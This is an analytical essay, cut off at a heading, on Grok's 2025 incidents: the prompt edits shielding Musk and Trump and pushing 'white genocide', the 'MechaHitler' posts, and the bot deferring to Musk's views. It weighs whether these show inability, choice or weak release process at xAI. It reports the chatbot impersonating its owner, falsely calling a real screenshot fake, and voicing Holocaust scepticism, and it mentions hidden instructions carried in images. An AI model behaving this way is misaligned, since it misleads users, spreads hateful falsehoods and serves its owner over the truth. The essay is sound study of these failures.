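# Grok's 2025 incidents as evidence about alignment at less safety-focused AI labs

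## xAI, Grok and the layers that shape a chatbot's answers

Grok is a chatbot that the American company xAI launched in November 2023. It answers questions in its own app, on the social network X and inside other companies' software. During 2025 its answers caused several scandals. It brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, praised Adolf Hitler, and looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's founder, before giving its own.

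These episodes are relevant to AI alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably behave as its developer intends, whether or not those intentions are good. A few labs with large safety teams developed many of the field's methods. xAI was not one of them, but it had ample money and strong models. If it could not get the behaviour it wanted, the ability to align a model has probably spread less widely than the ability to build one. That inference fails if xAI got roughly what it wanted, or if it shipped changes without checking them. Telling these cases apart requires knowing something about the company and how a chatbot produces its answers.

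### The company and its resources

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and has controlled it ever since. xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, gives this history. It treats both deals as transactions between companies under common control and warns investors that Musk will still decide shareholder votes after the listing. So from the spring of 2025, one company under Musk's control owned the chatbot, the platform on which it posted and the stream of other people's posts that it read.

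The prospectus describes Grok as "truth-seeking", which it defines as pursuing what is objectively true about reality. Musk's own account was more political. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that Musk saw Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning.

The company now publishes its models under the name SpaceXAI. It released its newest public model, Grok 4.7, on 21 September 2026. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, 2026) reports that the model beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on benchmarks of electrical engineering and legal work, trails it on most others, and costs much less per token (a word or piece of a word). Grok 5 is late. On 7 December, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) that the company had planned Grok 5 for the first quarter of the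 year and was still beta testing several versions of Grok 4.8.

xAI had ample resources in mid-2025, when the worst of the incidents happened. It trained Grok 4, its flagship model that summer, on the Colossus cluster in Memphis, which had about 200,000 graphics processors according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). SpaceX's accounts show that its AI segment put $12.7 billion into capital expenditure in 2025, compared with $8.0 billion for the rocket and satellite-internet segments combined. The AI segment lost $6.4 billion from operations on revenue of $3.2 billion. These figures cover the full year and include X, so they overstate what xAI had available to spend on Grok by July, but the order of magnitude is clear.

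xAI was not earning this money, of course. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt and scant revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. "Well resourced" here means that xAI could buy computing power and hire engineers on the scale of its larger rivals, which is the part that matters for judging what it was able to do.

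xAI's models were also capable. Musk presented Grok 4 in a livestream late on 9 July 2025, the day after the Hitler posts. Axios noted in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* that he and his researchers did not mention those posts in an hour. The education company DeepLearning.AI collected the launch results in *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. In xAI's own tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of PhD-level questions, Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools, against 21.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21% for OpenAI's o3. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 15.9%, nearly double the next best model's score.

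xAI's tests of its own product deserve some skepticism, but outside measurements mostly agreed with them. The independent tester Artificial Analysis placed Grok 4 ahead of the leading models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and one of three coding tests. It came second and fourth on the other two coding tests. These benchmarks don't measure whether a model behaves as its developer wants, but they do show that xAI's engineers were competent at training models.

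### Six layers between a question and an answer

A chatbot's answer comes from a model, which is a very large collection of numbers set by training. The model's input is a block of text containing the developer's standing instructions, any search results and the conversation so far. A checking program may then stop the answer before anyone sees it. Behaviour can go wrong at any of these layers, and some take far more time and money to change than others.

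**Pretraining data.** In pretraining, the developer trains a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and the model absorbs the facts, styles and opinions in it. xAI did not disclose its datasets for Grok 4 beyond broad categories such as mathematics and code. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that Grok's training material included posts from X. A model trained on such data can imitate a conspiracy theorist about as fluently as a physicist, and the later layers determine which it imitates.

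This is the slowest and most expensive layer to alter. Grok 4 took more than ten times the computing power of its predecessor. Training also takes time, even for a lab in a hurry. In June 2026, Musk promised a model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, the news agency IANS reported in *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). In mid-September he expected Grok 4.8 to finish its initial training within the week, but he didn't announce that it had moved on to the next stage until 10 November. One of his reasons for the delay was a rewrite of the training software, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). Developers can also continue pretraining an existing model on extra text, which is cheaper. The company did this with Grok 4.5, adding data from the coding assistant Cursor.

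**Post-training.** A pretrained model continues text. Post-training teaches it to act like an assistant and to refuse some requests consistently, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts at a task, an automatic grader or a human scores them, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well.

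Post-training can produce a testable model within weeks, while pretraining takes months. The base model for Grok 4.5 was complete by late May 2026, and SpaceX and Tesla were privately using a test version by 28 June, while reinforcement learning continued to improve it. Training examples have also become easier to produce. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) explains that, for the next version, the company had Grok 4.5 rewrite the fine-tuning conversations and used other automated checks to remove the bad ones.

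The side effects remain hard to predict. Grok 4.7 came out nine days after its planned release date of 12 September, and IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) relayed the likely reason: the penalty for long replies during reinforcement learning had been too heavy. The resulting model gave up early on difficult tasks and did not check its work properly. The engineers had presumably wanted only shorter replies, but a model that gives up early also writes less. They noticed the problem before release. Training signals that concern politics or tone can have similar side effects, which may be harder to spot on a benchmark.

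The **system prompt** is a set of written instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. The developer might use it to tell the model to answer briefly or to treat certain sources with suspicion. Changing it only requires editing a text file, with no training run, so a change costs almost nothing and can reach every user within minutes. This also means that one employee can change it at any time if nobody has set a rule against that.

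Mahadevan warned Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". The sentence changes which of its many learned ways of writing the model uses, without adding to the model's knowledge, and the person typing it may have only a rough idea of what the result will be. Since May 2025 xAI has published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so outsiders can inspect this layer more easily than any other part of the system under xAI's control.

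**Retrieval.** Before the model answers, software can fetch posts or web pages and add them to its input. Grok relies on retrieval more than most chatbots because of its live connection to X, which SpaceX advertises to investors as a way to ground answers in fresh information and diverse viewpoints. Unlike Grok 3, Grok 4 learned during training to use certain tools itself, so it can decide what to look up and which search terms to use.

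The retrieved material changes constantly, without any action by xAI. Anyone with an X account can add to it, including people who want Grok to say something appalling. xAI can change the search software without retraining the model, for instance to exclude some accounts or rank sources differently. But it cannot review in advance everything a search might return.

**The conversation thread.** The model also reads the earlier messages in the conversation. Users have full control over this layer and can change it by writing a single sentence. In a private chat, the thread consists of one user's messages and the model's earlier replies. On X, it can contain posts from several strangers, some of them trying to provoke the bot, and a model that tends to match the tone of what it has just read will start to sound like them. The developer has to determine how far the model resists this, either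 in post-training or in the system prompt.

**Filters on the output.** Finally, a separate program can inspect a finished answer and block it. A crude filter, which developers can add within hours, looks for forbidden words. A better one uses a second model to judge the text. On 9 July 2025, one day after the Hitler posts, xAI said it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", in a statement reproduced in the CBS News article *Musk unveils Grok 4 update*. The wording fits a filter, but the company did not describe the mechanism. A filter does not change the model. It blocks some bad answers, misses others, and usually blocks a few harmless ones too.

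Because these layers change at different speeds, the timing of a problem is a rough guide to its source. If a chatbot starts behaving strangely overnight and stops within hours, nobody has retrained it in between, so the trigger is probably in the prompt, the retrieved text or the thread. But the trigger doesn't fully explain the behavior, because the same new sentence in a system prompt may have no effect on one model and bring out something ugly in another that was trained differently.

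### Why three versions of Grok can disagree

People who write that "Grok said" something often don't specify which Grok they mean. The @grok bot is a public account on X. Users tag it under a post with a question such as "is this accurate?", and it replies publicly, often in fewer than 450 characters. On the Grok app and website, users have longer, private conversations. The developer interface, or API, lets outside programmers build Grok models into their own software.

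These products can run different models on the same day. IANS reported that in June 2026, while SpaceX and Tesla staff were testing Grok 4.5, Grok on X was running on a model about a third of that size. The company released Grok 4.7 first to programmers, through the API, Cursor and its own coding tool.

Even when the bot, the app and the API use the same model, the other layers differ. xAI writes separate instructions for the bot and the app, while programmers who use the API supply their own. According to DeepLearning.AI, Grok 4 could process up to 128,000 tokens at once in the app and 256,000 through the API at launch. The bot answers in threads that strangers have written, and the hate-speech measure that xAI announced in July 2025 concerned posts on X.

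A researcher who puts a thousand questions to the API therefore learns about the model but very little about what the bot will post in a hostile thread. A screenshot of the bot's post may reflect an instruction that the model never received through the API.

### The 2025 incidents in order

Czopek documented the episodes up to 8 July, and DeepLearning.AI recorded the first user reports that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's views. The images from late December led to the regulatory scrutiny that Bloomberg Government mentioned at the time of the SpaceX merger.

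| Date in 2025 | Product | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Grok app | Grok ignores sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation |
| May | @grok bot | Replies about baseball, animals and taxes bring up "white genocide" in South Africa |
| 8 July | @grok bot | Posts praise Hitler and adopt the name "MechaHitler" |
| 10 July onward | Grok app | Grok 4 searches X for Musk's statements before answering on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict |
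| November | @grok bot | Replies rank Musk above star athletes and famous thinkers |
| Late December | @grok bot | The bot posts sexualised images of real people at users' request |

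## Inability, choice and weak process as three explanations

Inability, choice or weak process could explain each of these incidents. We can distinguish these explanations by imagining that, the day before release, a competent tester had shown Musk and his engineers the answers Grok was about to give.

- If the explanation is inability, they would have disliked the answers and failed to get better ones. xAI had a certain behaviour in mind, worked to produce it, and lacked the skill to do so without serious side effects.
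- If it is choice, they would have approved. Grok did roughly what its owner wanted.
- If it is weak process, they would have corrected the answers and released a better version. xAI could have had the behaviour it wanted, but it shipped the change without adequate checks.

A developer can fail to align a system through inability at several stages. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, divide alignment into working out what the developer wants, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to act on it. In one example, a programmer wants a résumé-screening algorithm free of racial bias, so he removes race from the training data. He fails despite trying, because the algorithm still picks up race from names, addresses and schools.

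Changing a chatbot's politics poses a similar problem. Experts told The American Prospect (2025) that Musk was almost certainly trying to push Grok to the right through fine-tuning, the system prompt or both. According to the article, associations between concepts inside a model complicate this. An engineer who asks for bluntness about politics may also get the other things that blunt political posters tend to write.

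### Close neighbours of each explanation

A failure shows inability only if the lab tried. A lab that never wrote examples of the political tone it wanted hasn't found out whether it could teach that tone. In July 2025 roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote on X that a serious attempt would involve great care during post-training and, as a base case, thousands of tasteful answers to touchy questions. If xAI skipped that work to save time, its failure is poor evidence that the work is hard. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because a lab may skip the work when nobody there knows it is necessary, which is also a lack of skill.

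Choosing an outcome differs from tolerating a known risk of it. A developer might loosen a chatbot's limits to make it funnier, knowing that it will occasionally post something vile. That developer chose the looser limits but only tolerated the vile posts. If an engineer offered to remove those posts for free, with no loss of humour, the developer would accept, whereas a developer who wanted the posts would refuse.

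The third explanation is weak process, a lasting problem with the company rather than one employee's act. xAI blamed individuals twice in 2025. In February a cofounder said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone, according to Fortune (2025). In May the company said that an "unauthorized modification" had circumvented its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Both statements may be true, but neither explains why one person's edit could reach every user of the product. If the process was weak, somebody else will do something similar even after the employee responsible leaves or learns the rules.

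### One incident with all three causes

On 6 July 2025, a user asked the @grok bot whether there was evidence that Musk had interacted with Jeffrey Epstein. The bot replied in the first person, as though it were Musk. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* documented the reply, which disappeared almost a day later. Software engineer Sean Goedecke guessed that the system prompt contained something like an instruction to respond as Musk would, to steer Grok away from the friendly, left-leaning personality chatbots tend to have. A model with that instruction might naturally write "I" when asked about Musk.

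If Goedecke guessed right, all three explanations apply. xAI chose to give the model a personality like Musk's. It couldn't convey that personality precisely, and the model copied Musk's identity along with his opinions. Apparently nobody asked the new version a question about Musk before release, though that is a fairly obvious test. A different choice of personality, better control or an afternoon of testing would each have prevented the post. So it is usually more useful to ask how much each cause contributed than to pick one.

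### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about things that outsiders can at least partly observe.

| Observation | Inability | Choice | Weak process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer reverse the behaviour? | It tries, with partial success | Only if outsiders make the behaviour costly | Yes, once someone notices |
| How fast does a fix work? | Slowly; quick patches hide the fault or cause another | Quickly, if the developer decides it wants one | Within hours, by restoring the earlier version |
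| Does the model misbehave without the disputed instructions? | Often, or after only a mild nudge | Yes if training instilled the behaviour, no if the prompt did | No |
| Does the failure recur? | Yes, in new forms and despite repairs | The behaviour persists in one direction across versions | Yes, each time after another unchecked change |
| Does it serve the owner's interests? | Only by accident | Yes, as the owner sees them | Only by accident |

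A fast reversal is some evidence that the company didn't choose the behavior, but it isn't decisive, because a company might remove something its owner liked after advertisers or governments complained. Speed is also a poor guide to whether the company lacked skill or care, since switching a chatbot off works for every kind of fault. By xAI's own account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it temporarily disabled the bot in July after a faulty update had been live for 16 hours. The bot's behavior after it returns with its old instructions is more informative than the shutdown.

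Removing the disputed instructions is the closest thing here to a proper experiment, and comparing Grok with other companies' models makes it more informative. Simon Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, relayed an argument by Ian Bicking, another programmer, that a prompt edit doesn't push those other models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, the edit only triggered a weakness already in Grok. He blamed a looser approach to safety at xAI, which could mean that xAI didn't know how to train a sturdier model or that it preferred a looser one. His argument is therefore stronger evidence against a pure process failure than for inability.

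Repeated failures are also ambiguous. In mid-July xAI edited Grok 4's prompts to stop it from searching for Musk's views, and made a separate edit to stop it from giving a Hitler-themed surname (Willison, 2025). Problems so soon after the Hitler posts could mean that xAI couldn't control its models, or that it kept rushing releases. To tell which, we have to look at what came just before each failure. A series of unreviewed edits suggests weak process, while a fault that returns after careful repairs suggests inability.

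Musk's interests as owner are the hardest item to judge because they conflict. A partisan answer may please him but lose xAI a customer. People also misjudge their own interests and may want things that harm them.

### Did Grok do what Musk wanted?

The Hitler posts of 8 July prompted a short argument about whether they reflected inability or choice. James Medlock, who comments on politics on X, called them "a case of succeeding at alignment, given Elon's posts". He thought they embarrassed the company only because they expressed Musk's opinions so bluntly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment, found this too cynical. He argued that Musk had not intended Grok to proclaim itself "MechaHitler" and had gained nothing from it, since it made the campaign against "woke" AI look bad and alienated powerful people. X had also immediately removed Grok's ability to post.

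Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, strongly agreed with Yudkowsky, mainly because he thought Musk would have prevented what happened if he had known it was coming. He suspected that Musk's aim was rather vile, and he had read some of Grok's partisan answers from the preceding days as plausibly intended, but he thought the Hitler posts had missed even that aim. He also thought that xAI had probably tried to force Grok's politics into place with crude shortcuts, when it needed carefully curated training data.

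Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz have the stronger argument. Medlock compared the posts with Musk's opinions, but alignment, as used here, depends on what a developer wants its product to do. A restaurant owner who swears in the kitchen may still not want waiters to swear at customers. Even if Medlock was right about Musk's opinions, which is doubtful, he would still need to show that Musk wanted a public chatbot to express them in that form, and the quick shutdown suggests that Musk did not.

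The counterfactual is evidence that Musk didn't choose those posts, but he may still have chosen the direction in which Grok was moving when it produced them. Aaron Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* makes this point by comparing Grok to Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that posted hate speech on Twitter in 2016. He attributes Tay's racism to manipulation by users and poor safeguards, and Grok's behaviour at least partly to its design. The counterfactual also can't separate inability from weak process, since Musk would have disliked the posts in either case.

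Part of the disagreement comes from the word "alignment". Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which is roughly the sense used here, from social alignment, which means that a system pursues goals consistent with society's and takes into account everyone it affects. In their example, a man named Mark has a recommendation system that increases political polarisation on a social network. If he is dismayed because he wanted engagement and had not foreseen the side effect, they class it as a failure of direct alignment. If he finds out and does not change course, they class it as a failure of social alignment, even though the system and the harm are the same.

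On Yudkowsky's account, the Hitler posts failed both tests. A chatbot that reliably repeated its owner's politics would pass the direct test whatever the public thought of it, but whether it passed the social test would depend on the topic. Korinek and Balwit count a system as socially misaligned when it contradicts choices that society generally agrees on, and they accept that there is no such agreement on many matters. Most people agree that a chatbot should not praise Hitler, but they disagree about whether electing more Democrats would be harmful, as Grok said it would be in early July. Critics who call both answers "misaligned" are making two different complaints, and better engineering at xAI would address only the one about Hitler.

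### How far to trust the evidence

Much of the public record of what @grok posted is screenshots, partly because xAI deleted the worst posts. Anyone can fake a screenshot, and even a genuine one may omit part of what the model read. Mowshowitz warned in July that messages to Grok can carry invisible instructions. In one case, Grok repeated material connected with an earlier prank after reading an image containing an encoded message. A user may therefore have told the model to write a reply that looks spontaneous. This matters most for the inability explanation, because turning hateful unprompted is a much worse failure than doing so after a user's long effort to provoke it.

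Users could also try as many times as they liked, and they shared the worst results. Spitfire News put the Grok account's total at 15.5 million posts by early July 2025, so a few dozen notorious examples show that Grok could produce such posts but not how often it did.

*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader sample of 182,707 conversations involving the bot from March to early October 2025. Software that detects toxic language flagged 366 of the bot's replies, or 0.09%. Most of those involved obscene language or casual insults, often after a user had asked for a persona or sworn at the bot first. If xAI had planned for the bot to write hateful posts, one would expect to see more of them.

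Still, the software flagged no reply as a threat or an attack on someone's identity, though the period included 8 July. The sample evidently missed the worst of that day. It could not include posts that moderators had already deleted, so Migliarini and colleagues call their rate a lower bound. They had also cut their sampling in July to roughly 150 conversations per six hours, so the 16 hours of the faulty update would contribute only about 400 conversations. And many of the "white genocide" replies made false claims in polite prose, which a detector of toxic language will not catch.

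Asking Grok what happened does not help. After its first-person reply about Epstein went viral, it told several users that the screenshot was fake, although the reporter at Spitfire News had a screen recording of the original post. When X briefly suspended Grok's account in August, the bot gave conflicting reasons, according to AFP's *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025). Musk said, correctly, that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", as Vice reported. A language model has no record of its developer's decisions unless somebody puts one in its input, so it writes an explanation that sounds plausible.

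The system prompt is a partial exception, because the model receives it as input and can copy it out. In May, Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the altered prompt. But Grok can also invent a prompt, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned readers not to trust this one. An outsider can verify it only against a copy from the company.

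xAI's own statements contain the most detail and are the hardest to check. In its explanation of the Hitler posts, reproduced by Willison (2025), the company said it had run "multiple ablations", meaning it removed instructions and watched how the answers changed. It blamed three instructions. One described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line does not appear in the prompt history that xAI had published. Outsiders could test how models respond to the line, but they could not confirm that Grok had received it.

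Outsiders can see even less of Grok's training. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, said that a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt, but that nobody outside xAI could be sure without knowing the training data.

The company's accounts also shifted. According to PC Gamer, Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", a weakness in the model, and later blamed "a system prompt regression", a mistake in an update. Weak process is the most comfortable of the three explanations for xAI to admit. Blaming an outdated instruction or a careless employee does not imply that the engineers lack skill or that the owner wanted the result, and the company can announce a fix in the same statement. xAI gave such explanations in February, May and July. They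 may well be accurate, but xAI had a reason to offer them even if they were not, so they deserve less weight than the timing of the changes, the published prompts and tests that outsiders can repeat.

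## Weak release process, tested on the prompt edits of February and May 2025

xAI blamed improper edits to Grok's system prompt for two of the 2025 incidents. In February somebody added an instruction that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from criticism, and in May somebody added one about South Africa. Both cases look like weak process at first sight: a change went live, users complained and the company removed it. But both edits also favoured Musk, which is not what one would expect of random carelessness.

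### The February instruction

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and the new model soon embarrassed its owner by naming him and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. Within a week, an X user who posts as Wyatt Walls published screenshots of the model's instructions. One line, as VentureBeat reported, was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". It belonged to the instructions for handling search results, according to The Decoder (2025), so it affected which retrieved pages Grok would use and left its training alone. It didn't work very well. Walls got Grok to criticise both men anyway.

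Walls could find the line because xAI did not try to hide its prompts. Igor Babuschkin, the cofounder who led engineering, defended this policy in a post, arguing that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. He later deleted the post, which Willison reproduced.

Babuschkin was also the cofounder who blamed an employee for acting alone. He added that the person had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, that Musk had no part in it, and that the system was "working as it should" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Futurism later checked the instructions and found that the line was gone.

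That description is generous, because the public did the checking. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could really change the prompt without review. According to eWeek, Babuschkin answered that code reviewers had missed the change. Either the reviewers did not read a one-line edit that protected the company's owner by name, which would be a weak process, or they read it and saw nothing wrong, which would mean the edit fitted xAI's culture better than Babuschkin admitted.

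The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that Grok's answers about the two men stayed softer after the edit was removed, and that in tests in April it no longer named them as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. But Grok told Nolan that Musk amplifies disinformation, and AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) noted in mid-May that the bot had recently called him the likely "biggest disinformation spreader on X". A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so these few tests cannot establish that xAI softened Grok by means other than the edit.

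### The edit of 14 May

The May episode began just after the Trump administration had admitted a first group of white South Africans as refugees. On 13 May, Musk shared a video of white crosses along a South African road. Another user had captioned it with the claim that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When X users asked the @grok bot whether this was true, it corrected the claim, explaining that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

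At about 3:15 AM Pacific time the next day, somebody changed the bot's prompt. The time comes from xAI's later statement, which VentureBeat printed in full and which covers only the bot on X. That Wednesday, users who tagged the bot under all sorts of posts received commentary on attacks against white farmers and on "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts that one user had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and another had asked about a wrestling match. A third had only posted a video of a kitten playing with water.

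Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at The New York Times, was the first to document the pattern, and CNBC reproduced it. Grok did not always do this. When Gizmodo asked about a famous joke post on the cost of candles, Grok correctly called the post satire and did not mention South Africa.

The replies stopped within hours and many of them disappeared from X. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, as Platformer noted, and published its statement late on Thursday 15 May. The company said the change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", that this violated company policy, and that whoever made the change had circumvented the existing review process for prompts. It did not publish the instruction or explain how anyone had got around the review.

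### Why an instruction about South Africa reached baseball

When a podcast's X account asked about baseball player Gunnar Henderson's season, Grok gave a statistic, then continued, "Regarding the South African context". Nobody in the thread had mentioned South Africa. The phrase would make sense if xAI had supplied that context.

Grok receives the system prompt with every post it answers, whatever the topic. An instruction in the prompt can carry a condition, such as "if the user asks about South Africa", so that it mostly doesn't affect other answers. Defector's *Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* reproduces the text that Grok gave Zeynep Tufekci, which instead directed Grok to accept "white genocide" as real and make sure its responses reflected this, "even if the query is unrelated".

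xAI never confirmed that wording, but there is some independent support for the mechanism. Foulds, Feldman and Pan, in *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, report that outside researchers obtained similar responses by putting a short text before each prompt. The text was an order to always regard the claims as true and to cite the song. It had no clause about unrelated questions, so a blunt order with no condition may be enough to cause the leak. This doesn't prove that xAI's bot received such an order, only that one would suffice.

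Before the fix, Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photo from a dog show and asking "is this true?" Grok answered about white genocide. She told Newsday (2025) that chatbot answers normally vary, but these kept making nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and that a mistake made it appear far more often than intended.

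Experts quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* also considered changes to the model itself. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech suggested that a round of fine-tuning might have gone wrong, so that the model applied a newly learned pattern everywhere. He also mentioned a technique Anthropic demonstrated in 2024, when it amplified the internal features that represent the Golden Gate Bridge and produced a version of Claude that constantly brought up the bridge. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta thought a change to the prompt was more likely, a view that xAI's statement the next day supported. He argued that a subtler change to the model's weights would have taken much longer and would have affected only relevant questions.

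The offending text may not have been in the main system prompt. The X user Colin Fraser speculated that xAI's software had inserted it as a "Post Analysis", a block of notes about the post. That would fit the Henderson reply well, because the model would have taken South Africa to be part of the user's question. Someone reading the main prompt would then have found nothing wrong.

The edit changed Grok's topic much more than its opinion. In the same Henderson reply, Grok added that official data show farm murders as part of broader crime and that mainstream analyses find no conclusive evidence of genocide. In another reply, it wrote that it had been instructed to accept the genocide as real, then that it remained sceptical of any narrative. If whoever made the edit wanted persuasive propaganda, the edit worked poorly. This tells us little about what xAI could have achieved with some effort,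 because nobody seems to have tried the edit on a few ordinary questions.

### The Holocaust reply

On 15 May, when the South African replies had largely stopped, Grok answered a question about how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. It attributed the figure of six million to mainstream sources. Although a vast amount of evidence supports that figure, Grok said it was sceptical "without primary evidence" because people can manipulate numbers for political ends.

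The claim that a "programming error" caused this reply was probably Grok's guess about its own behaviour, which journalists passed on as an official explanation from xAI. The Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2025), in *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both*, attributes it to a statement that xAI gave to The Guardian, and DeepLearning.AI, in *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, also reports that the company linked the reply to the unauthorised change. But in The Guardian's published text, as in The Independent's, the phrase comes from one of Grok's own posts. The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the reply and the change were linked.

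The guess might still be right, because the instruction that Tufekci published also told Grok to stress the need for more primary data and to doubt mainstream narratives, and the Holocaust reply did both. The Decoder wrote that Grok had probably carried this scepticism over to another subject.

Dave Lee's simpler explanation was that Grok followed its normal instructions. The prompt that xAI published that Thursday described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and not blindly deferential to mainstream authority or media. If this line caused the reply, the reply was a harmful side effect of an instruction that xAI had approved and thought good enough to publish. That would be evidence of poor testing or poor control, not of anyone evading review.

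The exact times would help settle this. If xAI had already restored the old prompt when Grok wrote the reply, the approved instructions are the more likely cause. The company has given a time for the edit but none for its removal. By 21 May, Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about the Holocaust.

### Who made the edit?

Much of the "rogue employee" story also comes from Grok, which used the phrase in joking replies after xAI published its statement. xAI described an "unauthorized modification" and mentioned employees only when it promised that they would no longer be able to modify the prompt without review. It named nobody and did not report dismissing or disciplining anyone. No public account has identified the person since.

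One reason to think a lone employee made the edit is that it hurt everyone at xAI, including Musk. It made Grok look ridiculous and drew attention to the kind of political steering he accuses his rivals of. An owner who wanted Grok to share his views on South Africa could also have ordered the change openly and had engineers do it properly. And by Babuschkin's account, something similar had happened three months earlier.

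Gizmodo gave reasons to suspect that Musk was involved in the edit, though it acknowledged that it had no proof. Musk had long promoted the claim in question, and Grok had publicly contradicted a post he shared the day before. He had also intervened in a similar way in 2023, when he had engineers change Twitter's algorithm to promote his posts after one by President Biden drew more views than his own. Gizmodo also noted that Musk was travelling to Qatar, where it was early afternoon at the time of the edit, but this shows only that the odd hour in California does not rule him out.

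A third possibility, which Gizmodo also raised, is that workers at xAI saw Grok correct their boss and tried to tilt it in his favour without being asked. This matches the motive Babuschkin gave for the February edit, when the employee "saw the negative posts on X and thought it would help". It would explain why both edits suited Musk without an order from him. For May it is a guess, but it seems a better one than two unrelated accidents that both suited him.

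Weak process is part of the explanation for the May edit whether one employee acted alone or Musk ordered it. If one employee acted alone, a single person could rewrite the instructions of a bot with an audience of millions, a few months after the company had learned that this could happen. If Musk ordered the edit, he presumably did not want Grok to bring up farm murders in replies to pictures of dogs, so somebody still released the change without testing it. The dispute is over whether the edit was also Musk's choice.

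xAI could resolve most of this with records that it ought to have. A version history would show the exact text, the account that submitted it and whoever approved it. Messages from the preceding day would show whether anyone had asked for the change. Sworn testimony from the people involved would also carry far more weight than a post on X.

### The checks that software companies normally use

A change to a large online service usually passes several checks before it reaches everyone. A second engineer must review and approve it. Automated tests run the new version on a fixed set of cases and block the release if the results are wrong. The company then releases the change to a small share of users, called a canary release, and restores the old version if something breaks. *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* (Han Lee, 2025), an analysis of the May episode for a community of machine-learning engineers,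 argues that companies should treat prompts the same way, with version numbers, tests and gradual release. It also recommends shadow releases, in which the new version processes real requests but users never see its answers.

Almost any of these checks would have caught the May edit. It would very likely have failed an automated test of twenty ordinary questions about sport and television. A canary release to 1% of requests would have exposed the problem while the other 99% still went to the old version. Assuming a prompt change was responsible, Riedl concluded that xAI had deployed it "without sufficient testing".

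The February edit, by contrast, made Grok leave out certain sources, and an omission doesn't look like a malfunction. A test for off-topic answers would not have caught it. Catching it required someone to read the edit and object, so the failure of human review matters more in that case.

Other AI companies are not especially disciplined about releasing changes either. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and Platformer observed that AI labs constantly adjust their system prompts, often without telling anyone. When the programmer Drew Breunig read Claude's 17,000-word prompt, he found many short additions that seemed to patch problems discovered after release. Quick prompt edits are normal in the industry, but xAI was more unusual in saying twice in three months that someone inside the company had changed the prompt for political effect without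 permission.

### xAI's promises and the July failure

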